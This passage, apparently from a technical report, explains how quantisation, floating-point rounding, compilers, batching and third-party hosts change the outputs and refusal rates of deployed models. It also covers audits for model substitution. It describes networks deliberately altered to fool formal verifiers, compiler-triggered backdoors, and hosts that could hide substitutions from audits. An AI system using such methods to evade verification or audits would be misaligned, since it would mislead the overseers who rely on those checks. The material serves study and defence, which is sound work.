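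The third step prevents false alarms. In Kaya's tests with inserted openings, an 8-bit version changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four unchanged models with different random seeds and temperatures, and 18% to 28% of harmful prompts got a refusal in some runs and compliance in others. A single reply that becomes harmful after quantisation is therefore weak evidence against quantisation, though the team may still want to fix it.

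The comparison may need many prompts. At 4 bits, 18% of verdicts changed for two of Kaya's models. At that rate, the earlier formula for paired tests gives about 620 prompts to show equivalence within 5 points and about 3,870 to show it within 2 points. Kaya used 562 prompts and a 5-point margin. For Llama 3.2 3B with inserted openings, the 90% interval ran from -3.0 to 3.0 points, which is inside the margin and so establishes equivalence. On the jailbreaks, even the wider 95% interval, from -14.0 to -6.2 points, was entirely outside the margin.

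A candidate that fails may need only a different quantisation method or more bits, but the replacement has to go through the same comparison. The comparison is needed even when perplexity or accuracy is good, and Kadadekar recommends running quality and safety tests in parallel. Customers of a hosted model may have to make the comparison themselves, since some hosts quantise without telling them.

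## Formally verified networks that behave differently once deployed

The tests described so far cover only the inputs that somebody chose to run. A formal verifier is a program that tries to cover a whole range of inputs with a mathematical proof. For an image classifier, it usually tries to prove that no attacker can change the label of a given image without altering the image by more than a small distance. Developers of safety-critical systems, including aircraft, want this kind of assurance. But the proof normally applies to an ideal network that does exact arithmetic, while the deployed network does floating-point arithmetic.

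### What a verifier proves

There are far too many nearby images to test one by one, so interval bound propagation, one of the simplest methods of proof, tracks the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network could take.

Suppose a tiny bracket classifier takes two measurements of a photograph, x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.3. It has two neurons,

A = max(0, x1 - x2)

B = max(0, x1 + x2 - 0.5),

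and it calls the bracket defective if the score A + B - 0.2 is above 0. The table shows the ranges when each measurement may move by up to 0.1, and then by up to 0.15.

| Quantity | Original value | Range for moves up to 0.1 | Range for moves up to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| x2 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
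| Score | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | -0.1 to 1.1 |

A is lowest when x1 is at its lowest and x2 is at its highest, because the neuron subtracts x2. If the measurements move by up to 0.1, the score can't fall below 0.1, which proves the label "defective" for every combination of measurements in the range.

With moves of up to 0.15, the range includes negative scores, so the method can't prove that the label is safe. The label is still safe, though. A is lowest when x2 is 0.45 and B is lowest when x2 is 0.15, so they can't reach their lowest values together. For moves of this size, A + B always equals 2 × x1 - 0.5, so the true score never falls below 0.2.

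Methods that can miss true results in this way are called incomplete. Complete verifiers can, in principle, give an exact answer, but they take much longer. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the best verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons for some properties.

Robustness proofs often cover only changes that are small compared with the disturbances that matter in a factory. A common limit for small colour photographs lets each pixel value change by up to 2 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, while dimming the lamps to 80% could take a pixel from 200 to 160. A proof for the 2-step limit covers faint noise and subtle tampering, but the factory would still have to test dim light separately.

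### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. Szász and colleagues point out that there are two claims it could be certifying, one about the exact score f(x; θ) and one about r(x; θ, E), the score that a computer returns in environment E. If a positive score means "defective", the two verification problems are:

- Theoretical: show that f(x'; θ) > 0 for every x' within the chosen distance of x.
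- Practical: show that r(x'; θ, E) > 0 for every such x', in every environment E where the network may run.

A verifier can solve the theoretical problem even though it uses floating-point numbers itself. It rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the exact value always stays between them. The computer's value can still fall outside, as the earlier sum 2^24 + 1 - 2^24 shows. The exact answer is 1, and these are the results in single precision:

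| Order of operations | Verifier's bounds | Computer's result |
|---|---|---|
| 2^24 - 2^24 + 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 |
| 2^24 + 1 - 2^24 | 0 to 2 | 0 |

If the verifier uses the first order and the production computer uses the second, the verifier correctly proves that the exact sum is 1, but the computer returns 0. With a cut-off of 0.5, the computer then gives the label that the verifier ruled out.

If both had used the second order, the bounds would have contained the computer's result. Interval methods can therefore be practically sound when the verifier is given the precision and order of every operation, but it usually isn't. There are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers two at a time, a neuron may add hundreds, and on some GPUs the order changes between runs.

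A verifier could allow for any order by using a standard result from numerical analysis. When a computer adds n numbers, the error is at most about

(n - 1) × u × (the sum of their absolute values),

where u is 2^-24 in single precision. For the sum above, this comes to about 4, so the result must lie between -3 and 5. That range does contain 0, but it's too wide to establish whether the score is positive. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes much more computation than theoretical soundness.

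To test existing verifiers, researchers altered networks so that their behaviour would depend on the environment. One altered network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images. It scored 98.11% at one number precision and 0.11% at another, far below the roughly 10% expected from guessing. Other altered networks changed their behaviour with the software library, the processor or the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). None of the ten verifier configurations tested was sound for all deployments.

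### Do ordinary networks fail this way?

Szász and colleagues made these networks to fail, and a developer could fairly object that nobody would produce one by accident. An earlier study, Jia and Rinard's *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), partly answers this objection because it used two image classifiers that were trained to resist attacks and not altered afterward. For each classifier, Jia and Rinard took 32 images and darkened each one until it was only just inside the region where MIPVerify, a complete verifier, certified the label as safe. They then searched for a nearby image that got a different label, using five ways to compute the same network on a CPU or GPU.

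The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Its success rate depended heavily on the method of calculation, even though the network and the proof stayed the same. It succeeded in 32 of 64 cases with a fast GPU algorithm known for larger rounding errors, and in 8 to 18 of 64 with each of the other four methods.

The starting images were extreme, though, because Jia and Rinard had adjusted each one until the verifier only just accepted it. An incomplete verifier, CROWN, proved 29 of the 32 original digits safe but none of the darkened ones. Because CROWN is conservative, it did not certify the cases where rounding mattered.

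Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, investigated whether such caution is enough by testing an incomplete certifier whose developers had formally proved it correct for exact arithmetic. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray searched around every certified test image at the standard distances and found no false certificate. False certificates existed for other starting images, but only at distances of about two millionths or less, far too small to matter in practice.

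Murray then altered the three networks to magnify their rounding errors. They lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but 24, 204 and 370 of their certified test images, respectively, now had false certificates at the standard distances. The certifier could not tell the altered networks from the ordinary ones because it never checked the rounding errors. This risk looks small for an ordinary network that the team trained itself, but it is more serious for a network from a supplier the team has no reason to trust.

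### How often compilation changes an answer

Developers often pass a finished model through a compiler, which rewrites its calculations to run faster on a particular chip. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example. A compiler turned

((0.1 × x + 0.3) - 0.1)/√1.0 into 0.1 × x + 0.2.

The two formulas are algebraically equal, but a computer rounds at different points in each. Chen and colleagues compiled six unaltered image classifiers with three compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. Between 99.94% and 100% of test images kept the same predicted labels after compilation. At the lowest rate, 30 of the bracket factory's 50,000 monthly verdicts would change.

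In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also measured how often original and compiled models disagree, but under random noise, which is closer to a robustness objective. They ran 840 checks, using 20 inputs for each of 21 image tasks and two compilers, TorchInductor and TensorRT. For each check, they added about as much noise as the classifier could take while keeping its label 99% of the time. They then kept drawing noisy copies to determine whether the two models disagreed on more than 1 copy in 1,000. The disagreement rate was at or below that limit in 817 checks and above it in 4, and 19 checks were inconclusive. The median rate was about 4 in 10,000 for TorchInductor and less than 1 in 10,000 for TensorRT.

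When Li and colleagues ran noisy images one at a time instead of in batches of 256, TensorRT's version of a digit classifier changed 4 of 25,088 labels, while TorchInductor's versions changed none. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) also reports no changed top choices in its trials at two 16-bit precisions.

Together with the processor comparisons by Schlögl and colleagues, these results suggest that ordinary image classifiers seldom change their answers when only the order of arithmetic changes. A margin of 1 percentage point would easily cover the difference. But even if random noise rarely changes a model's answers, an attacker could still search for the exceptions. Chen and colleagues looked for inputs on which a model's top two scores were almost tied. In 31 of 100 popular models, they found inputs whose label changed on compilation,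 even though nobody had altered the models.

Some other kinds of model change their answers much more often. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules bound to them. For each random seed, it generates five candidate structures and ranks them by confidence. In *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, Pazienza (2026) ran it with the same inputs and seeds on two generations of Google's TPU chips. The top-ranked candidate changed in 18.0% of 300 predictions. Recompiling on the same TPU never changed it.

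This is probably because the best two candidates often have nearly equal scores. They also tend to have similar shapes, so the practical effect was smaller. The answer switched between correct and incorrect in 3% to 4% of predictions, compared with about 10% when Pazienza changed the seed. An objective that requires the same candidate every time would fail badly here, but one that limits the change in accuracy might pass.

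A network can also amplify small differences internally. In a spiking network, units send a pulse only when a value crosses a threshold, so a rounding error can determine whether a unit sends a pulse. *Learning Without Clocks* (2026) reports that one such network, moved between two types of GPU with identical inputs, batch size and deterministic settings, changed at least one prediction on 11 of 99 clips. Amplified rounding errors are an explanation that fits the network's design, but this is an inference and the sample is small.

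### When the compiler has a fault

Compilers can also change a model through bugs, not only through rounding. In one version of Torch-TensorRT, a fault made the compiled model use nearest-neighbour resampling where the original used bilinear. Li and colleagues reproduced it in a digit classifier that straightens each image before classifying it. The faulty compiled model disagreed with the original on 0.52% of 10,000 undisturbed images and on 6.5% of images under random noise. After the repair, the two models agreed on all 10,000 undisturbed images.

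A second fault affected a model running at 16-bit precision and changed 1,942 of 10,000 undisturbed predictions. Its effect varied between inputs. Of the 30 inputs that Li and colleagues examined under noise, 21 showed too many disagreements, 6 were inconclusive and 3 passed. A team that tested only those three would have missed the fault.

Ordinary testing would have exposed both faults, but it can miss others. Li and colleagues imitated a compiler error by changing the weights of one layer by a relative 20%. Only 1 of 1,000 undisturbed predictions changed. Under noise, the rate at which the compiled model lost a label that the original kept rose about eightfold, from 0.25 to 2.1 per 1,000. As with quantisation, the team deploying the model therefore has to compare the original and compiled versions on disturbed photographs as well as clean ones.

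### Following the deployed arithmetic exactly

A team can make a proof apply in production by holding the production environment constant and having the verifier reproduce its arithmetic step by step. The processor, library version, number format, batch size and order of addition in every sum all have to stay the same. A library's deterministic setting isn't enough, because it doesn't show which order the library uses, and the verifier has to add in that order too.

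*TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check computations done on other people's machines, mentions measurement tools that can work out the order of additions from outside the system. It also notes that libraries with reproducible operations are slower and take more engineering effort. The team also loses flexibility, because a new graphics card or a faster library may require a new proof.

Verifying the actual program code removes some of the guesswork about how a network will behave once deployed. Rounding can break even simple properties of that code. SoftSign, a function used in some networks, divides x by |x| + 1 and should never decrease as x grows. Manino and colleagues show that in single precision it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 when x is about 0.000003 higher. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would miss this decrease.

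General-purpose tools for checking C programs do model this rounding, but they aren't ready for neural networks. Manino and colleagues tried eight of them on 912 examples, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the examples, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. The wrong verdicts are a serious problem because a proof is meant to remove doubt. The tools also had trouble with anything larger than a single layer.

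### Allowing for the rounding error

Instead of reproducing every operation, a verifier can put a limit on the total rounding error and leave room for it. Murray does this with a method that measures how quickly a network's scores can change. Let m be the gap between the highest score and a competing one, L the fastest rate at which that gap can change as the image changes, and ε the distance. In exact arithmetic, the label is safe if, for every competing label,

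m > L × ε.

Murray requires instead that

m > L × ε + e,

where e is a limit on how much rounding could reduce the gap anywhere within the distance. The extra term makes the test harder to pass. On five of six networks, the share of test inputs certified fell by between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points. On the sixth, a classifier of small colour photographs, it fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. Measuring the rounding errors against a double-precision run of the network brought that back up to about 33%.

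The new certifier rejected every false certificate from Murray's earlier experiments, and it certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard distances. It takes a few milliseconds per input. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for single-precision rounding, certified almost nothing on four of the five networks where Murray compared the two.

Murray's certifier is the most practical of the recent attempts, but it handles only networks built from simple fully connected layers. Its guarantees hold only if the computer rounds each operation in the standard way, so they do not cover fused operations, special-purpose GPU routines or low-precision accelerators, which many production systems use for speed. The certifier lost no certificates when it allowed for rounding in double precision, but it can certify nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

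Pazienza found that extra precision also made AlphaFold 3 more consistent across hardware. Five types of accelerator agreed on nearly every prediction when the main part of the network used single precision instead of a 16-bit format and the matrix products used the highest available precision. Neither change was enough alone. Raising precision is a useful engineering fix for ordinary models, but it doesn't prove anything about untested inputs.

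### Fixed-point arithmetic

Integers avoid the problem of ordering because their sum is the same in any order, as long as the computer can store every intermediate result. Fixed-point arithmetic uses this property by storing each number as an integer multiple of a fixed step, such as 0.01.

The number of bits in the accumulator, which holds the running sum, can change the result of an addition. Suppose a chip stores sums as integers from -128 to 127 and replaces anything larger with 127. Then 100 + 100 - 100 gives 27, while 100 - 100 + 100 gives 100. An accumulator with enough bits to hold every intermediate sum gives 100 in both cases.

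Jia and Rinard describe a related method for floating-point hardware. If all inputs to a layer are multiples of a step s0 and all weights are multiples of s1, every exact sum is a multiple of s0 × s1. When the hardware's error is less than half of s0 × s1, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer. If s0 × s1 is 0.001, for example, rounding removes any error below 0.0005.

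Some verifiers already work on the integer version of a network. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas translate the network's exact bit-level arithmetic into an optimisation problem, targeting small processors in safety-critical machines. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) studies how hard such verification is and treats the arithmetic as part of the verifier's input.

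As with any quantised model, the team has to verify the version it will release, not the original. The fixed-point version may lose some accuracy, which may be acceptable for a small network on a factory controller. It can run on any chip that does the integer arithmetic correctly.

### Checking that a certificate applies

Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state what their proofs require of the software that runs the network. A certificate for the bracket classifier should therefore list the model file, number format, permitted hardware and software, and the distance and images it covers. The proof starts from the model's input, so it doesn't cover the camera, the decoder or the resizer.

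The factory can check part of this with the same paired replay it uses for other differences. If the verifier reproduced the production arithmetic exactly, every output in the replay must match the verifier's own calculation to the last digit. A single mismatch means that the production machine computes differently from the one described in the proof. If the verifier allowed for rounding error, the outputs may differ, but only within the stated limit. A replay without mismatches doesn't prove that none can occur, since a library may switch to another algorithm for a batch size that the replay never used.

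## One open-weight language model served by many hosts

Developers of open-weight language models publish the models' parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. Many companies run these models and sell access through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns text. A team can test the downloaded weights on its own computers and then rent the same model from a host, but it often can't inspect the host's hardware, software and settings, as teams usually could in the earlier cases. Comparing hosts shows how far the environment can change a model's behavior even when the weights are supposed to be the same.

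### What can differ

Hosts of the same model may differ in:

- number precision, with the effects described earlier;
- the chat template, which turns a conversation into the single stretch of text that the model reads, with markers for who is speaking;
- the system prompt, standing instructions that a host may add before the user's message;
- sampling settings, such as temperature and penalties for repeating words;
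- reasoning, which some models write out before answering only if the host switches it on;
- limits on the length of prompts and replies;
- tool-call parsing, the code that finds a request to use a tool, such as a search engine, in the model's output;
- the inference software that runs the model.

How often a model reasons can vary widely between hosts. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) examined 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, each being one host's service for the model. The model reasoned on at least 99% of requests at eleven endpoints, on 38% at one, and on none at three. A safety test at one of the eleven would be weak evidence about the three where the model never reasoned.

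Template and parsing faults can disable a feature almost entirely. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the open-source inference program vLLM. Moonshot's own API had produced 1,286 valid tool calls on a test of about 4,000 requests. The downloaded model on vLLM produced 218. The engineer found three causes:

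1. vLLM dropped a setting that ends the prompt with a marker opening the assistant's turn, so the model carried on the conversation as plain text instead of replying. No error message appeared.
2. If an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template pasted the list's code into the prompt.
3. The parser expected tool calls with names like "functions.search:2" and threw away valid calls that the model had labelled "search:2".

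After repairs, the count rose to about 1,000. More than 300 other calls still failed validation, some because the model called a tool that the request had not offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the offered tools. The API also corrects badly formed labels from earlier in the conversation before the model reads them. Neither safeguard is part of the weights, so a robustness result from the official API partly depends on software that people who download the model don't get.

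Inference software alone can change a model's score. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on six inference programs with the same weights, prompts, 16-bit precision and type of GPU. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the best and worst programs were less than 0.4 points apart for three of the models. The gap was 10.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 16.6 for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, and Ollama scored lowest on both. Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to rounding and partly to default settings, which engineers can correct.

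### Why one server can answer the same prompt differently

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. At a temperature of 0, the server takes the most probable one, so a prompt should always get the same reply. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". In 1,000 runs at temperature 0, the model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Once two replies differ, their later tokens tend to differ more, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

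Thinking Machines shows that language models, when producing text, hardly ever use operations that add up results in the unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish. Such operations are therefore mostly not why a language model's outputs vary, although this is a common explanation. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same numbers every time.

The cause is usually the number of other people using the server. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can calculate whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the parts. This changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. The number of requests can thus alter a reply, although other users' text doesn't leak into it. The server would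 give identical replies to an identical set of requests, but each user controls only one request in the set.

Batch-invariant software keeps the order of additions the same whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, the simplest way to do this is to divide the work the same way every time, which made that operation about 20% slower. Attention, the step in which the model draws on earlier text, is harder because the sums get longer as the text grows. The solution is to split each sum into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces. A sum over 1,000 stored entries becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

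With these changes, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. A smaller Qwen model on one GPU took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short replies with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after Thinking Machines improved the attention step. Much of the remaining slowdown came from unoptimised code.

Batch invariance makes a single host's replies repeatable, but two hosts with different GPUs or library versions can still give different replies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that reasoning models are the most sensitive to changes of GPU and batch size, because a small early difference can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

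Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batching also changes refusals. In three small models at temperature 0, batching changed 0.51% of safety verdicts according to an automatic scorer. Manual review confirmed only 17 of 63 candidate changes, which lowers the estimated rate to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from zero to 2.4%, and safety verdicts changed about as often as answers to ordinary questions. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspicious cases, 22 changed verdict with standard vLLM and none with batch-invariant software.

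One person did the manual review, and larger models might behave differently. Still, these rates are far below the drops in refusals that Kadadekar found after some kinds of quantisation. A team with limited time should first check what numerical precision the host uses.

### Model Equality Testing

A customer who can't inspect a host can still compare the text it returns with text from the published weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The customer sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, usually at temperature 1, and collects several replies to each prompt from both. The test checks whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution.

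It needs a way to measure how similar two replies are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which they have the same character, so "cat" and "cap" have a similarity of 2. Let r and r' be two replies from the reference to the same prompt, h and h' two replies from the host, and k their similarity. The distance between host and reference is

D = E[k(r, r')] + E[k(h, h')] - 2 × E[k(r, h)],

where E means the average. This is a version of the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. If the host serves the same model, its replies resemble the reference's replies as much as they resemble each other, and D is zero.

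Suppose the reference returns "cat" and "cap" and the host returns "dog" and "dot". The similarity is 2 within each pair. Between the pairs, only "cat" and "dot" share a letter in the same position, so the average is 0.25 and the estimate of D is 2 + 2 - 0.5 = 3.5. If the host had returned "cat" and "can", the average between the pairs would be 2.25 and the estimate would be -0.5. An estimate from a small sample can be negative even though the true distance can't. The tester draws both sets from the reference many times to learn how large an estimate chance alone can produce.

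In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of ten replies per prompt from each side. At the 5% significance level, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a change) was 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

They then tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Because 16-bit weights are common and widely accepted, an endpoint failed only if its text differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. Eleven endpoints failed. Four belonged to Perplexity, three to Amazon, two to Groq, and one each to Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, although GPT-3.5 Turbo is a different model from a different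 company. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no host saw the results before publication.)

Passing the test does not prove that the other 20 endpoints served the published model, because Model Equality Testing is, despite its name, an ordinary significance test, not an equivalence test. It has no margin for acceptable differences, so with enough replies it would flag a difference too small for any customer to care about.

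### Moonshot's checks on its own hosts

Moonshot has a commercial reason to care how other companies run its models, because customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) says that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check this. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the verifier sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the host's tool calls with stored results from Moonshot's API.

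One of its scores combines two shares. Precision, P, is the share of the host's tool calls that come at the right point, and recall, R, is the share of the expected calls that the host makes. The combined score is

F1 = 2 × P × R/(P + R).

The repaired vLLM installation had a precision of 82.0% and a recall of 85.2%, for an F1 score of 83.6%. This score is hard to interpret without a second run of the official API, which would show how much of the 16.4-point gap from 100% is normal variation between runs.

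Moonshot later released a broader set of checks with its Kimi K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users had reported to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot also tested various hosts and found widespread differences between their results and the official API's, but the announcement gives no figures for individual hosts. Moonshot competes with these hosts, so independent results would be more convincing.

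The first of the six checks confirms that the host enforces the right sampling settings. The others cover reading text in images, harder visual questions, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The mathematics test allows replies of up to 98,304 tokens because long replies reveal cache faults and quantisation damage that short ones do not. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Kimi also gives hosts early access to new models, creating a pre-production stage shared between companies in which hosts can find faults before customers do. However, none of the six checks covers refusals or deliberate attacks.

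### Which model is behind the name?

Parikh identifies models by their answers to requests such as "Name a bird. Reply with one word only." Most models give similar answers, but each also has some unusual answers that it repeats. Parikh recorded the answers of 94 models and then attributed new answers to the model most likely to have given them. Forty answers were enough to pick the right model 92.5% of the time.

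In October 2026, Parikh applied the method to 96 endpoints for 13 open-weight models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to hosts. Ninety-two matched the model they advertised. An endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick answered like Gemma 4, a Google model, and identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three replies. It also billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 tokens, as Gemma's hosts did, while other Maverick hosts billed 15, 40 and 21. The host replied that it served Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts. Six days after Parikh reported the finding, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

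The other three mismatches are less clear. One looked like Kimi K2.5 with reasoning switched off, and Parikh could not resolve the other two.

Outright substitution therefore seems rare, at least on this marketplace, but smaller differences were common. Twenty-two endpoints gave significantly different answers from other hosts of the same model, though 18 of these still matched the advertised model. Nineteen endpoints billed for more input tokens than others serving the same model did for the same message, which suggests an added system prompt or a different chat template.

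An added prompt can cause false alarms in tests that compare text. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, added system prompts to five models without changing their weights. Model Equality Testing falsely reported a different model 67% of the time, compared with 7% for their own test. Their test offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and compares which one the model picks. Small changes to the prompt rarely alter that choice.

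### Checking token probabilities

Other audits use the published model to measure how probable the returned text is. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) scores a host's reply this way and ranks it among many replies from the published model to the same prompt. If the host is serving the same model, every rank is equally likely. A host whose replies often rank near one end is probably serving something else.

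*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with a harder case, in which a host answers most requests with the advertised model and sends a few to a cheaper one. For each token, the tester calculates its surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gave it. The score for a whole reply is

z = (total surprisal - expected surprisal)/standard deviation.

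If a reply has a total surprisal of 48 where 30 would be typical and the standard deviation is 5, then z is 3.6.

A host's settings can also raise or lower these scores, but they tend to shift all the replies together. The tester therefore finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero and counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the tester runs the real model under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations that vary in temperature, repetition penalty, system prompt and precision, and takes the most permissive result.

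With 200 requests per audit, *API-TAIL* flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. Nobody could inspect these endpoints, but their documentation and a short test of their settings had suggested they were honest. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the replies, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank test never detected it when their thresholds were loose enough to accept all the same configurations.

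But *API-TAIL* also failed to detect any substitution in one setting, where Qwen3.6-27B, an older release of the advertised model, ran on its developer's own platform. The method detected the same substitute 69% of the time when another company hosted it. A host's settings can therefore hide a substitution as well as look like one.

### Same model, same robustness?

A customer can be misled about robustness even if all these audits are right about the model. The differences in text among the 80 replies about Feynman are no reason to think any of them was less safe. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between hosts accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the differences between their scores on a programming test. Some pairs of hosts produced very different text but had similar scores.

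The opposite error is more dangerous. A model is rarely close to refusing a request to name a bird or continue a Wikipedia article, so a host could pass a test that uses those prompts and still comply with more jailbreaks, for example because its system prompt tells the model to be as helpful as possible.

Several of the newer tests are designed to ignore this kind of change. *API-TAIL* treats a default system prompt as legitimate, and Wang and colleagues count an alarm caused by one as false. That makes sense if the aim is to catch a host that swaps models to save money. But a customer with a robustness objective would want to be alerted, since a system prompt can change what the model refuses.

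The closest evidence on safety comes from Pape and colleagues, who also ran JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests and attacks. The vulnerability of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B to these attacks varied by 8.9 points when only the inference program changed. That is a large difference for a component customers seldom see, but the result comes from one model on the researchers' own hardware. None of the audits of commercial hosts above measured refusals or resistance to attack, so they don't show how much safety varies between hosts in practice.

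A customer can measure it with the same tools. Gao and colleagues note that their test can compare a verdict on each reply instead of its characters. If the verdict is whether the model refused, the distance becomes the average over prompts of

(p - q)²,

where p is the reference model's refusal rate on a prompt and q is the host's. Suppose the reference refuses one jailbreak 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, while the host does the reverse. Both refuse 70% overall, but the distance is 0.16, so the test can detect a change that the average hides. To show that a host is as robust as the reference, the customer still needs a margin and the equivalence test described earlier.

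The customer also has to make sure the test reaches the right host. By default, OpenRouter chooses the host for each request, and on the day of Parikh's audit, four of ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick routed this way went to the endpoint serving Gemma 4. The customer can specify the host instead, as Parikh did. Sending one's own system prompt may also help. This reduced the unexplained tokens from 19 to 1 at the Kimi K2.5 endpoint, presumably by replacing a hidden default, but didn't change their number at two other endpoints.

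*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* warns that a dishonest host could spot unusual prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Jailbreak prompts are easy to spot, so a safety test that uses them is probably more vulnerable to this than a test that uses ordinary questions.

A host can supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed model, but such proofs have been extremely slow to produce. Gao and colleagues cite a method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, check only a small, selected fraction of requests and report that this lowers a server's throughput by less than 1%. If hosts adopted such a scheme, and the proofs also covered the template, system prompt and sampling settings, customers could rely much more on robustness tests they had run on their own machines.

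## Claude and GPT-4o, 2025 to 2026: faults that pre-release tests missed

A company that serves its own model can inspect everything hidden from its customers, including the hardware, sampling settings and system prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI had this access and tested their models before release, but users still encountered faults that the tests had missed. Both companies later published accounts that detail the causes and dates but give few figures for how much worse the answers became.

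### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. It wants users to get answers of the same quality from all three, a goal closer to score equivalence than to bitwise identity. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed or rolled back |
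|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| Server misconfiguration | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, Opus 3 on 12 September |

The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for prompts of up to a million tokens, an upcoming feature. These servers gave worse answers. At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August.

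A fault that affects a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. Some users therefore had problems for hours while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

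The misconfiguration affected TPU servers. A setting meant to speed them up occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

### How the most probable token disappeared

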